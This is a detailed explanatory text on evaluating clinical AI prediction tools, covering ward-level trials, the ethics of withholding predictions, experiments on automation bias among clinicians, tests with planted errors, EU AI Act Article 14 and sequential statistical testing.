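The strongest test randomly assigns whole wards, clinics or caregivers to work with or without the system and compares the outcomes of all their patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this design. It measures how using the system affects patients' outcomes, which is what the overseer ultimately cares about. It also keeps a doctor who sees alerts for some patients from applying what they learn to patients in the comparison group.

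A recent example is the trial of CONCERN, an early warning system that looks for signs of deterioration in nurses' notes and records. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In units with the system, 0.55 percent of patients died in the hospital, compared with 0.95 percent in units without it, or about one fewer death for every 250 patients. This comparison does not depend on whether CONCERN's individual warnings appeared to come true.

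Weaker comparisons can make a tool look more beneficial than it is. University of Toronto's *AI tool reduces risk of unexpected hospital deaths by 26 per cent* describes the results of CHARTWatch, a warning system, after a Toronto hospital introduced it on one ward. But *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, notes that when the study also allowed for changes in a comparison group, the estimate became imprecise and was compatible with no effect. A study at Mount Sinai in New York used comparison units where the software created alerts but didn't send them. However, the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

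Even good trials have had mixed results. The same review cites one trial in which machine learning for sepsis monitoring was followed by shorter stays and fewer deaths, and another that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. A trial can also show an improvement in a step of care that may not help patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that sepsis alerts in a Thai hospital raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 percent, but cut the median wait by only four minutes.

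If a trial finds no benefit, the predictor may still be accurate. Staff may have ignored it, or had no effective treatment to offer. A silent trial beforehand, in which staff don't see the predictions, helps to separate these explanations. A positive result depends on the people and treatments in the trial as well as the predictor, so another hospital may not get the same benefit.

### The ethics of withholding a warning

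Hiding a prediction may deprive a patient of treatment. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) set out the objection that a doctor who could see an accurate risk score has a duty to consider it, and that a patient who doesn't know the hospital is withholding one cannot ask for it. Asking for consent respects patients' choices, but volunteers may differ from other patients, which would bias the results.

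As with a new drug, nobody yet knows whether patients are better off with a new system. Doctors call this uncertainty *clinical equipoise*. In the first example, the patients whose flags stayed hidden did better than those whose flags were shown.

That reply no longer holds once a system has proved its value, but Chislett and colleagues offer another. When predictions lead to successful treatment, they distort the data that developers need to update the system. For example, doctors prescribe statins to patients with a high score on QRISK3, which estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. If the developers retrained it on those treated patients, it would underestimate the risk of similar people, and doctors might leave them untreated. A randomly chosen *hold-out set* of patients without scores would prevent this. Their doctors would judge their risk in the ordinary way and could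 still prescribe any treatment. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that there is often no viable alternative, but accepts that if even one missing score is unacceptable, everyone must use a less accurate model.

The potential harm of withholding a prediction depends on what is being predicted. Chislett and colleagues think a hold-out set may be defensible for SPARRA, a Scottish model that estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year, because a missing score is unlikely to cause immediate harm. They reject a hold-out set for Epic's sepsis model, even with consent, because the patients are already in the hospital and could die quickly if their sepsis is missed.

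Their case against withholding sepsis scores assumes that the scores help. That is reasonable when updating a proven system, but a hospital deciding whether to adopt one does not yet know whether its scores help. It could run the model silently, then turn on the alerts ward by ward in random order. Every ward would eventually get the alerts, and those still waiting would serve as the comparison. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial in Wales that used this design, known as a *stepped wedge*, to introduce a model predicting emergency admissions.

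If the alerts are already on and turning them off would be too dangerous, the hospital can compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. A patient who scores 70 is much like one who scores 69, except that staff receive an alert about the first. This comparison requires many patients near the threshold, and it is weak evidence of how alerts affect patients with the highest scores.

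## Testing whether overseers catch wrong advice

A trial that compares whole wards can show that patients do better when staff see a system's predictions, but not whether staff would notice a wrong one. Patients can benefit a lot from a system even if the people who are supposed to check it approve nearly everything, and the hospital may not discover this lack of scrutiny until the system starts to fail.

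*Automation bias* is following an automated recommendation, or failing to act without one, when other available information should have prevented the error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) names two forms. In a *commission error*, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a nurse calls the emergency team for a plainly well patient because the sepsis score is high. In an *omission error*, a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a nurse sees that a patient is shivering and confused but waits because the score is low.

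In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) traces the idea to aviation research and says medical researchers took it up later. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because of a false alarm, or overlook a failing one because no alarm sounded.

Omission errors are harder to notice because there is no bad advice to point to. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also spent less time looking at those cases. The group was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

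### How a good average hides the errors

The strongest evidence that AI helps clinicians comes from screening, but the large gains there could occur even if radiologists rarely caught the AI's mistakes. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard mammogram reading or to reading with AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and their workload fell by 44 percent.

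Suppose radiologists are right 80 percent of the time when the AI's advice is right and 20 percent of the time when it is wrong. If the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, their overall accuracy is 77 percent, which wouldn't make anyone suspect a problem. If a new scanner then raises the AI's error rate to 30 percent, their accuracy drops to 62 percent. It drops because the AI makes more errors, while the radiologists catch the same share of them as before.

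### Twelve wrong suggestions among forty mammograms

The invented figures of 80 and 20 percent are close to a real result. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, which helps guide follow-up care. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram that appeared to come from an AI system, but no AI had produced it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

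| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. When the system suggested too high a category, the inexperienced group was significantly more likely than the others to accept it.

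These percentages compare mammograms that came with correct suggestions to different mammograms that came with wrong ones. They don't show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 misleading cases without a suggestion, and some of those cases may have been harder.

Overseers can do worse on the cases an AI gets wrong even before they see its advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists judge whether skin lesions in 24 images were benign or malignant, first alone and then after seeing an AI's advice. With the advice, they were right in 70 percent of the cases where it was right and 44 percent of those where it was wrong, a gap of 27 points before rounding. But their first answers already differed by 16 points, 67 percent against 51, so the advice accounted for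 only about 10 of the 27 points. The mammogram figures may also reflect a difference in unaided accuracy, though it would have to be very large to explain a gap of 60 points.

The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have enlarged the effect, since people in the experiments on streaks trusted a source more after a run of correct predictions. But every radiologist saw those ten first, so the study has no comparison group. To test this, researchers would have to show some randomly chosen radiologists a first set that contained errors, then give everyone the same 40 mammograms.

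A more recent experiment with a similar opening points tentatively in the other direction. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 nurses and physicians first saw four correct AI recommendations. The fifth was wrong, and 28 of the 68 (41 percent) accepted it. They accepted about 51 percent of the later wrong recommendations. If the run of correct recommendations had made them less careful, they should have accepted the fifth more often than the later ones. However, the mistake in the fifth case may have been more obvious, and again every participant saw the run, so there was no comparison group.

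### Why the results differ so much

Three of the newer experiments used written cases or X-rays. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) is the most rigorous in one respect, because participants were randomly assigned to receive faulty advice or not. In this experiment, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and criticize AI, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent consulted the chatbot.

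Choudhury and colleagues asked each of 68 participants, 59 of them nurses, to accept or reject the recommendations in 21 short cases. The recommendation was wrong in 11 of them. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 94 radiographers and radiography students on X-rays of arms and hands. They used a real AI that had done well in the laboratory but poorly on hospital images, so the errors participants saw were ones the AI had actually made.

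| Overseers | Share of advice that was wrong | Result with wrong advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 | 20–46% correct | 80–82% with right advice |
| 44 physicians | 3 of 6 | Average score of 73% over all six cases | 85% with error-free advice |
| 68 nurses and physicians | 11 of 21 | Accepted 50% | Accepted 84% of right advice |
| 223 dermatologists | 5 of 24 | 44% correct | 51% alone on the same images |
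| 94 radiographers and students | 9 of 21 | 58% correct | 62% alone on the same X-rays |

The results differ partly because the experiments use different comparisons, as the last column shows. The first three compare wrong advice with right advice, while the other two compare wrong advice with the same people's unaided answers, which produces a much smaller gap. The physicians' figure also understates the harm, because it averages three faulty cases with three sound ones. If both groups did equally well on the sound cases, the faulty advice lowered scores by about 23 points on the faulty ones. The radiographers' loss of about 5 points is the least certain, since Rainey and colleagues report no statistically significant change when the AI was wrong.

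Expertise explains some of the remaining difference between the dermatologists and the nurses. Dermatologists routinely judge skin lesions, while the nurses were assessing diagnoses, which is usually a physician's job. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

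Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report an even larger difference. When the AI's advice was wrong, clinicians still in training were right 0 percent of the time and fully trained clinicians were right 67 percent of the time. The paper's percentages imply that the 0 percent figure comes from only four decisions, so it is very weak evidence on its own.

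The more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI, including when it was right. With its help, those with more than five years in the field improved by 1.1 points and the others by 0.7, which is no real difference.

Another explanation Sánchez offers is how easily the overseer can check the advice. A radiologist can check a flagged spot on a scan by looking at it again. Checking a fluent written diagnosis takes a physician much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. In a trial of 50 physicians that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on difficult written cases. Physicians who could use it scored 76 percent and those who couldn't scored 74 percent, so the physicians with access apparently could not tell when to take its advice.

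Sánchez calls this a hypothesis, and the experiments in the table don't fit it neatly. Radiologists and dermatologists can both look at the image again, yet the radiologists followed wrong advice far more than the dermatologists did. The number of possible answers may also matter, because moving a mammogram rating one step along a scale is a smaller change than switching a skin lesion from "benign" to "malignant".

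### When following wrong advice is reasonable

In many of these experiments, participants had good reason to believe the system. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, makes this point about a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told the workers that the AI was 85 percent accurate and arranged the practice cases to match. In the main test of the first experiment, they reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, which left it 58 percent accurate. Collins objects to calling the workers biased for acting on information that the experimenters had designed to deceive them.

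The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose a worker is 75 percent sure of an answer and the AI disagrees. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the worker's, the worker should choose whichever answer is more likely to be right. That means switching if the AI is 85 percent accurate, but not if it is 58 percent accurate. The worker who switched made the right choice for the system the experimenters had described.

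Dratsch and colleagues did something milder. They presented invented suggestions as an AI's and made the first ten correct, so a radiologist who deferred to the system afterward had some reason to. Such deference may also have little to do with whether the advice comes from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a human expert.

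Experimenters can answer the objection by telling participants how accurate the AI really is. Küper and colleagues told the dermatologists that the AI was about 80 percent accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 images. They also put the right and wrong advice in random order to avoid a misleading streak at the start. On the images where the AI was wrong, the dermatologists had reached 569 correct answers alone, and they still gave up 82 of them.

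Feedback did not stop Choudhury's participants from accepting wrong advice. They learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right, so they could see that the AI was wrong about half the time. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

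Even honest experiments don't answer a deeper version of the objection. A dermatologist who copied the AI every time would have been right on 79 percent of the images, while the dermatologists who used their own judgment ended up right on 65 percent. They ignored correct advice in 1,245 of the 1,384 cases where it would have fixed a mistake. Collins thinks relying too little on AI is the more common problem, and cites a 2024 analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

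This is a good argument against blaming the overseer, but it doesn't help a hospital that relies on the overseer as a safeguard. A radiologist may have good reasons to follow a well-tested system and still miss a cancer that the system missed. The hospital needs to know how often this would happen, whether or not it counts as a bias.

### A test with known errors

A hospital can test whether overseers catch wrong advice by using past cases whose outcomes it already knows. The overseer first records a judgment, ideally with a level of confidence, then sees the system's advice and gives a final answer. The confidence level matters because switching answers may be sensible for an overseer who was 55 percent sure but usually isn't for one who was 95 percent sure.

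Some of the advice in the test has to be wrong, and the overseer must not know which. Real errors from the system's log are better than invented ones because they are the mistakes the overseer will face. The errors should include missing alerts as well as false alarms, with separate results for each, since a nurse who is good at dismissing false alarms may still overlook a patient the system never flagged.

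The advice in a test should be wrong about as often as it is in real use. In the experiments above, between a fifth and a half of the advice was wrong, which could make people more suspicious than they would be at work. The mix of cases can also be unrealistic. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half the mammograms showed cancer, whereas standard reading in the Swedish trial found cancer in about 1 in 200.

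A realistic test needs many cases because errors must be as rare in the test as they are in practice. If the system errs in 5 percent of cases, the hospital needs 400 cases to include 20 errors. The hospital can spread these cases over many overseers and several months by mixing a few into ordinary work, as airports do when they project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. With live patients, this is safe only if the software reveals each planted error as soon as the overseer answers, before anyone acts on it.

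The hospital also needs to know how well the overseer does without advice. The recorded first answers provide a comparison, but people may try less hard when they know that advice is coming. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had their radiologists read all the mammograms without AI, then again with it after a six-week break. Asking for a first answer can also make people more independent of the advice than usual, so if the ward normally shows advice immediately, the test should do the same in a random share of cases.

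Suppose 20 nurses each review 20 past charts and decide whether to call a doctor. The software's advice is wrong on two of each nurse's charts, or 40 of the 400.

| | Advice right (360) | Advice wrong (40) | All (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the advice | 288 (80%) | 28 (70%) | 316 (79%) |
| Correct answers gained | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| Correct answers lost | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Correct after seeing the advice | 342 (95%) | 14 (35%) | 356 (89%) |

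The software raised the nurses' accuracy from 79 to 89 percent, but they accepted 65 percent of its wrong advice. Of the 40 charts the software got wrong, the nurses were right on 28 before seeing its advice and on 14 afterward. Their final accuracy was also slightly below that of the software, which was right on 360 charts.

Whether the advice is worth using depends on how much harm the mistakes do and how often the software is wrong. The nurses gained about four correct answers for each one they lost, so if a lost answer does more than four times as much harm as a gained one prevents, the ward is better off without the advice. The advice adds 15 correct answers for every 100 charts on which it is right and removes 35 for every 100 on which it is wrong. If the nurses kept responding to it in the same way and the software's error rate rose from 10 to more than 30 percent, they would give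 fewer correct answers with it than without it.

The test's most important result rests on only 28 correct answers, of which the nurses lost 14. The true share lost could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 69 percent, and the range is wider if a few nurses account for most of the losses. This is enough evidence to establish that the nurses aren't a dependable safeguard, but not enough to rank one nurse against another.

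### Explanations and first answers

RSNA lists the safeguards that Dratsch suggested: showing users the system's confidence level, teaching them how it reaches its results, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The first two rely on people being able to use the extra information to spot errors.

Rainey and colleagues tested something close to this. Before the AI's diagnosis, participants saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced it. On X-rays that showed an injury or disease, their accuracy fell from 66 to 58 percent after the heatmap, then rose to 72 percent once they saw the diagnosis. Because the heatmap always came first, the experiment can't show how it would have affected accuracy if it had appeared alongside the diagnosis. The AI's stated confidence wasn't a reliable guide either, since it gave one wrong answer with 99.3 percent confidence.

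People may not read explanations at all. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to predict which university students would drop out. In one case, they hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside the AI's explanation. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent missed the hidden instruction. In 45 percent of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice and explanation.

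The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what everyone had already chosen. Participants generally spent about half as long on advice that matched their first answer. This saves time, but it means overseers give an explanation the least attention when they and the system have made the same mistake. Longer reading was not associated with better answers. Participants who decided within two seconds were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those who took more than 20 seconds, probably because they lingered over the harder cases.

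Sánchez adds that most explanations of this kind are approximations that a separate method computes after the prediction. A tiny change to the input can alter them, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may raise trust without making errors easier to see.

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice has somewhat better support. Spillner and colleagues summarize three earlier experiments. In one, people who had to answer first performed better with the AI. In another, they agreed with the AI less often. In the third, measures of this kind reduced overreliance more than explanations did, though participants liked them less.

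Agreeing less often is an improvement only when the advice is wrong. The dermatologists, who committed to an answer before seeing the advice, ignored nine-tenths of the advice that would have corrected them. Collins noticed that in the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, every measure that made people less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A hospital that tries such a measure should rerun the test and look at both columns of the table, because nurses may accept fewer errors only because they are following less advice of any kind.

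The evidence on training has the same gap. The physicians in Pakistan were still misled after 20 hours of training, but as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts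 on it. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The law counts credit scoring and many medical devices as high-risk. The 2024 text set starting dates of August 2, 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a lender or hospital has to check which date now applies to its system.

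Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, and a person can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it. A provider could point to a warning in the manual and an override button even if the nurses who use the software accept 65 percent of its mistakes. But the article requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a hospital can measure how effective its own oversight is by running a test with known errors.

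## Deciding how far to rely on the predictor and when to reconsider

A hospital that has logged every prediction, scored the predictions against a baseline and tested its nurses with known errors still has to decide which alerts staff should act on. People often decide this by intuition as the results come in. Experiments suggest that this works poorly unless they learn whether each piece of advice was right, and that many people trust the adviser too much at first.

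### Where trust starts

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people learn from an adviser's results. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot which answer to argue for. It argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions with some participants, and for the wrong answer on all four with others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer.

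| Experiment | Confidence in own answer to the fifth question | Feedback after each question | Switched after an always-right record | Switched after an always-wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | 48% |

In the third experiment, the chatbot argued for a wrong answer on the last question regardless of its record. The 67 percent who followed the previously perfect adviser therefore gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. Without feedback, people didn't distinguish the bad adviser from the good one. The difference between 48 and 38 percent could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that they preferred the bad one.

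Participants who received no feedback resisted some of the false claims. In their first four conversations in the third experiment, the chatbot won 81 percent of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48 percent when it argued for a falsehood. But the falsehoods did not make them trust it less on the last question.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is "lost rather than gained". In their fourth experiment, where everyone got feedback, participants sided with chatbots in 83 percent of disagreements on the first question, and with human advisers in 50 percent. After four correct answers, the figure for chatbots was 90 percent, not a significant increase.

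If this is right, lucky hits may preserve excessive initial trust more than they build new trust. An overseer who trusts a new program too much and then sees five lucky hits has no reason to lower that trust. Explaining how streaks arise would not help much, because the excess trust was there before the streak.

However, some of the same results suggest that hits also build trust when trust has room to grow. In the third experiment, 67 percent of participants followed the always-right adviser when feedback had confirmed its answers, compared with 38 percent without feedback. The fourth experiment's comparison was also uneven, because the chatbot argued for the truth more often on the first question than on the last. Using a fairer starting figure, Jones and colleagues found a rise from 74 to 90 percent, though the rise was only marginally significant in another version of the analysis.

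The coin-flip experiments fit this mixed account. Few students paid for the first sealed prediction, so trust began low and a lucky run could raise it a lot. A fluent chatbot inspires more confidence at the start than an envelope from an unknown source. An overseer should therefore write down a starting estimate of the predictor's accuracy, and the reason for it, before seeing any results.

These participants were mostly students with no money at stake, and had five short conversations with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. A nurse who has used the same program for a year has had far more chances to learn, if someone reports the outcomes.

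### Feedback compared with explanations

Feedback may also do more than explanations to change how people use a system. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) asked 1,511 people online to estimate how likely couples from a speed-dating event were to want a second date. Participants made an estimate alone, then revised it after seeing an AI's estimate. Some also saw which factors most influenced the AI's estimates, either in general or for that couple, and some learned the real outcome after each case.

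In both of the study's experiments, outcome feedback moved people's estimates closer to the AI's by about 0.3 standard deviations on the study's scale. Explanations had no reliable effect. Following the AI more was sensible on average, since it was right about 79 percent of the time and usually did better than the participants. But feedback improved their accuracy only a little, and the improvement was not statistically significant in the second experiment.

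One reason may be that feedback made people's reactions more extreme. The share of estimates that went past the AI's figure rose from 8 to 21 percent, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3 to 7 percent. When following the AI had made an estimate worse, people relied on it less in the next case. Following an AI that is right 79 percent of the time will still often make an estimate worse, and one such result is weak evidence about how the AI will do on the next couple.

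People can learn subtler lessons from feedback too. A predictor's stated probabilities may be wrong but still useful, as in the scoring example. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can correct such probabilities in their heads. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants saw moving dots, an AI's answer about which color had more, and its stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told if it was. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

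With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55 percent in the first ten trials to 87 percent in the last ten. They did about as well when the AI was underconfident. When the confidence scores were reversed, so that the AI was right more often when it reported lower confidence, accuracy rose only from 42 to 69 percent, and 44 percent of participants never learned the pattern. Initial trust was again too high. Li and Steyvers estimate that participants began by treating a stated confidence of 50 percent as a 65 percent chance of being right.

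The task was unusually favorable to learning because feedback was instant and the scores were so informative that an ideal judge could have been right 97 percent of the time. A hospital whose program overstates risk should correct the displayed probabilities instead of hoping that each nurse learns to discount them.

### Single cases or running totals

Even with feedback, people often report no change in their beliefs. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how accurate it would be in future. On average, their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule would imply.

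The same researchers reanalyzed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) and found that 67 percent of the estimates hadn't changed. When participants did change an estimate, they changed it by nearly as much as Bayes' rule implied. The average therefore combined many unchanged estimates with some substantial changes. An estimate may have stayed the same only because someone rounded to the nearest ten, but participants who never changed theirs ended each task about 30 percentage points away from the AI's real accuracy, compared with 21 points for the rest.

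Biswas and colleagues also name a different failure, in which a person's belief changes but their reliance does not, though they did not study it. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues may contain an example. Participants rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61 percent switched to its answer on the last question. An organization that surveys its staff about their trust in a system should also check how much they rely on it.

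Showing people one case at a time exposes them to a lot of noise. A predictor that is right 80 percent of the time will get at least two of five cases wrong about a quarter of the time. Over 100 cases, its hit rate will usually be between 72 and 88 percent. A running total would keep most of those short bad runs from misleading the overseer, and Biswas and colleagues suggest that designers test cumulative summaries.

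Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of feedback directly. The closest evidence suggests that summaries may make little difference. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, then revised their estimate after seeing an AI's recommendation. About half of them first learned how accurate the AI was overall and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21. Both groups revised their estimates in broadly the same ways, such as changing them most when the AI contradicted a view they were very sure of. But participants who learned the AI's accuracy were told it at the start and did not see a running total, and Ahn and colleagues cite earlier work in which stated accuracy did affect trust.

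The evidence that some feedback is better than none is fairly good, because Jones and colleagues assigned it at random, but it doesn't establish which form is best. It is reasonable to show staff individual cases so they can learn what the errors look like, such as software ignoring a patient's medication. Decisions about reliance should rest on the total across cases, because you can't tell from a single case how often the software is wrong.

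### Setting the acceptance rule first

An *acceptance rule* is the standard a predictor must meet before people rely on it. The overseer should write this rule, like the definition of a hit, before seeing any results. Otherwise, someone who already likes the system can decide that a disappointing result was good enough. The rule should also cover inconclusive results, which would normally change nothing.

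The rule has to weigh false alarms against misses. Take the two versions of the hospital alert from the section on counting misses. Both flag 200 of 1,000 patients, but the useful one catches 30 of the 50 who deteriorate and the useless one catches only 10. Suppose that missing a patient who deteriorates does 20 times as much harm as an unneeded check, and that checking such a patient in time prevents the harm.

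| Policy | Unneeded checks | Patients missed | Total cost, in unneeded checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nobody | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Check everybody | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Check those with a useless alert | 190 | 40 | 990 |
| Check those with a useful alert | 170 | 20 | 570 |

Following the useful alert is the best policy when a miss is between about 6 and 39 times as bad as an unneeded check. Below that range, the ward would do better to check nobody, and above it, to check everybody. Following the useless alert is never the best policy. It ties with checking nobody and checking everybody when a miss is 19 times as bad as an unneeded check, and at any other ratio one of those two is better.

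People will disagree about how bad a miss is, but they may not need to agree on a number. If the doctors say 10 and the nurses say 30, both figures favor the useful alert. If one group says 5, the disagreement matters, and the hospital should settle it before the test.

Reliance can also increase in steps. At first, nurses might treat the alert as an extra prompt and keep doing all their usual rounds. If the alert meets the rule, they could use it to decide whom to see first. The hospital would let a low score replace a routine check only after a stricter test, because skipping the check removes the chance of catching what the software missed. For this last step, the rule should limit missed patients as well as total cost, and require a minimum result on the test with known errors.

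### Keeping reliance within the cases tested

A good record applies to the kinds of cases that produced it. Suppose the hospital moves the useful alert to a ward where only 10 in 1,000 patients deteriorate. If the software still catches 60 percent of them and flags 18 percent of the others, it will give 6 correct alerts and about 180 false ones. The share of alerts that are right falls from 15 percent to about 3 percent, although the software has not changed.

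If a miss is still as bad as 20 unneeded checks, using the alert on the new ward would be as bad as about 257 unneeded checks, compared with 200 for checking nobody. The software is therefore not worth using on the new ward, although it is on the other one.

Overseers are unlikely to make this adjustment unprompted. In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people carried their trust in the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher that participants rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 or 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. Some carryover is reasonable, because a well-made system may be good at several things, but the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. If hospital staff like the software on one ward, the hospital should expect them to trust it on the next before anyone has tested it there.

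The rule should list the patients, decisions and time horizon that the test covered. Outside that list, staff can treat a prediction as a reason to look more closely, but should not skip a check because of it.

### Why checking until the record looks good misleads

Most overseers will check the results every week instead of waiting until the end of a test, and they may be tempted to stop when the predictor is doing well. But even if a predictor guesses by flipping a coin, its hits will eventually outnumber its misses by ten, or by any other number, if the count goes on long enough. An overseer who stops the test at that point will make a predictor with no skill look good.

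Standard statistical tests do not protect against this, because they are designed for a number of cases fixed beforehand. A test that wrongly passes an unskilled predictor 2.5 percent of the time when used once will do so about 10 percent of the time if the overseer applies it after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first pass. With no limit on the number of checks, an unskilled predictor is certain to pass eventually.

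Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about the practice to the 1940s, when the mathematician William Feller noticed it in research on extrasensory perception. It remains common. In an anonymous survey they cite, 56 percent of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. One researcher who later disavowed a famous finding about "power posing" recalled that checking during the study had seemed like a way to save money.

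Checking the results early doesn't affect Bayes' rule if the prior is an honest belief formed before seeing them. But a vendor and a hospital may start with very different priors, so it helps to have a test that doesn't need one.

### A test that allows repeated checking

The overseer can keep a running product of the likelihood ratios, starting at 1. In the earlier example of 80 percent accuracy against a coin flip, each hit multiplies the product by 1.6 and each miss by 0.4. The predictor passes if the product ever reaches 20. An unskilled predictor has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, however often the overseer checks it.

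The reason is easiest to see if we treat the product as money. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on the predictor. If the predictor is only flipping coins, each bet is equally likely to multiply the gambler's money by 1.6 or by 0.4. These average to 1, so the bet is fair. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) states that in a series of fair bets, the chance of *ever* doubling one's money is at most one half.

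The same reasoning gives the figure for 20. If many such gamblers each stop on reaching $20, they still have $1 each on average, because every bet was fair. If more than 5 percent of them had reached $20, the winners' money alone would push the average above $1, since nobody can have a negative balance. In general, the chance that the product ever reaches a number *c* is at most 1/*c*. This is *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville proved in 1939.

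Here is a record with two misses:

| Predictions | Results | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 hits | 2.56 |
| 3 | Miss | 1.02 |
| 4–7 | 4 hits | 6.71 |
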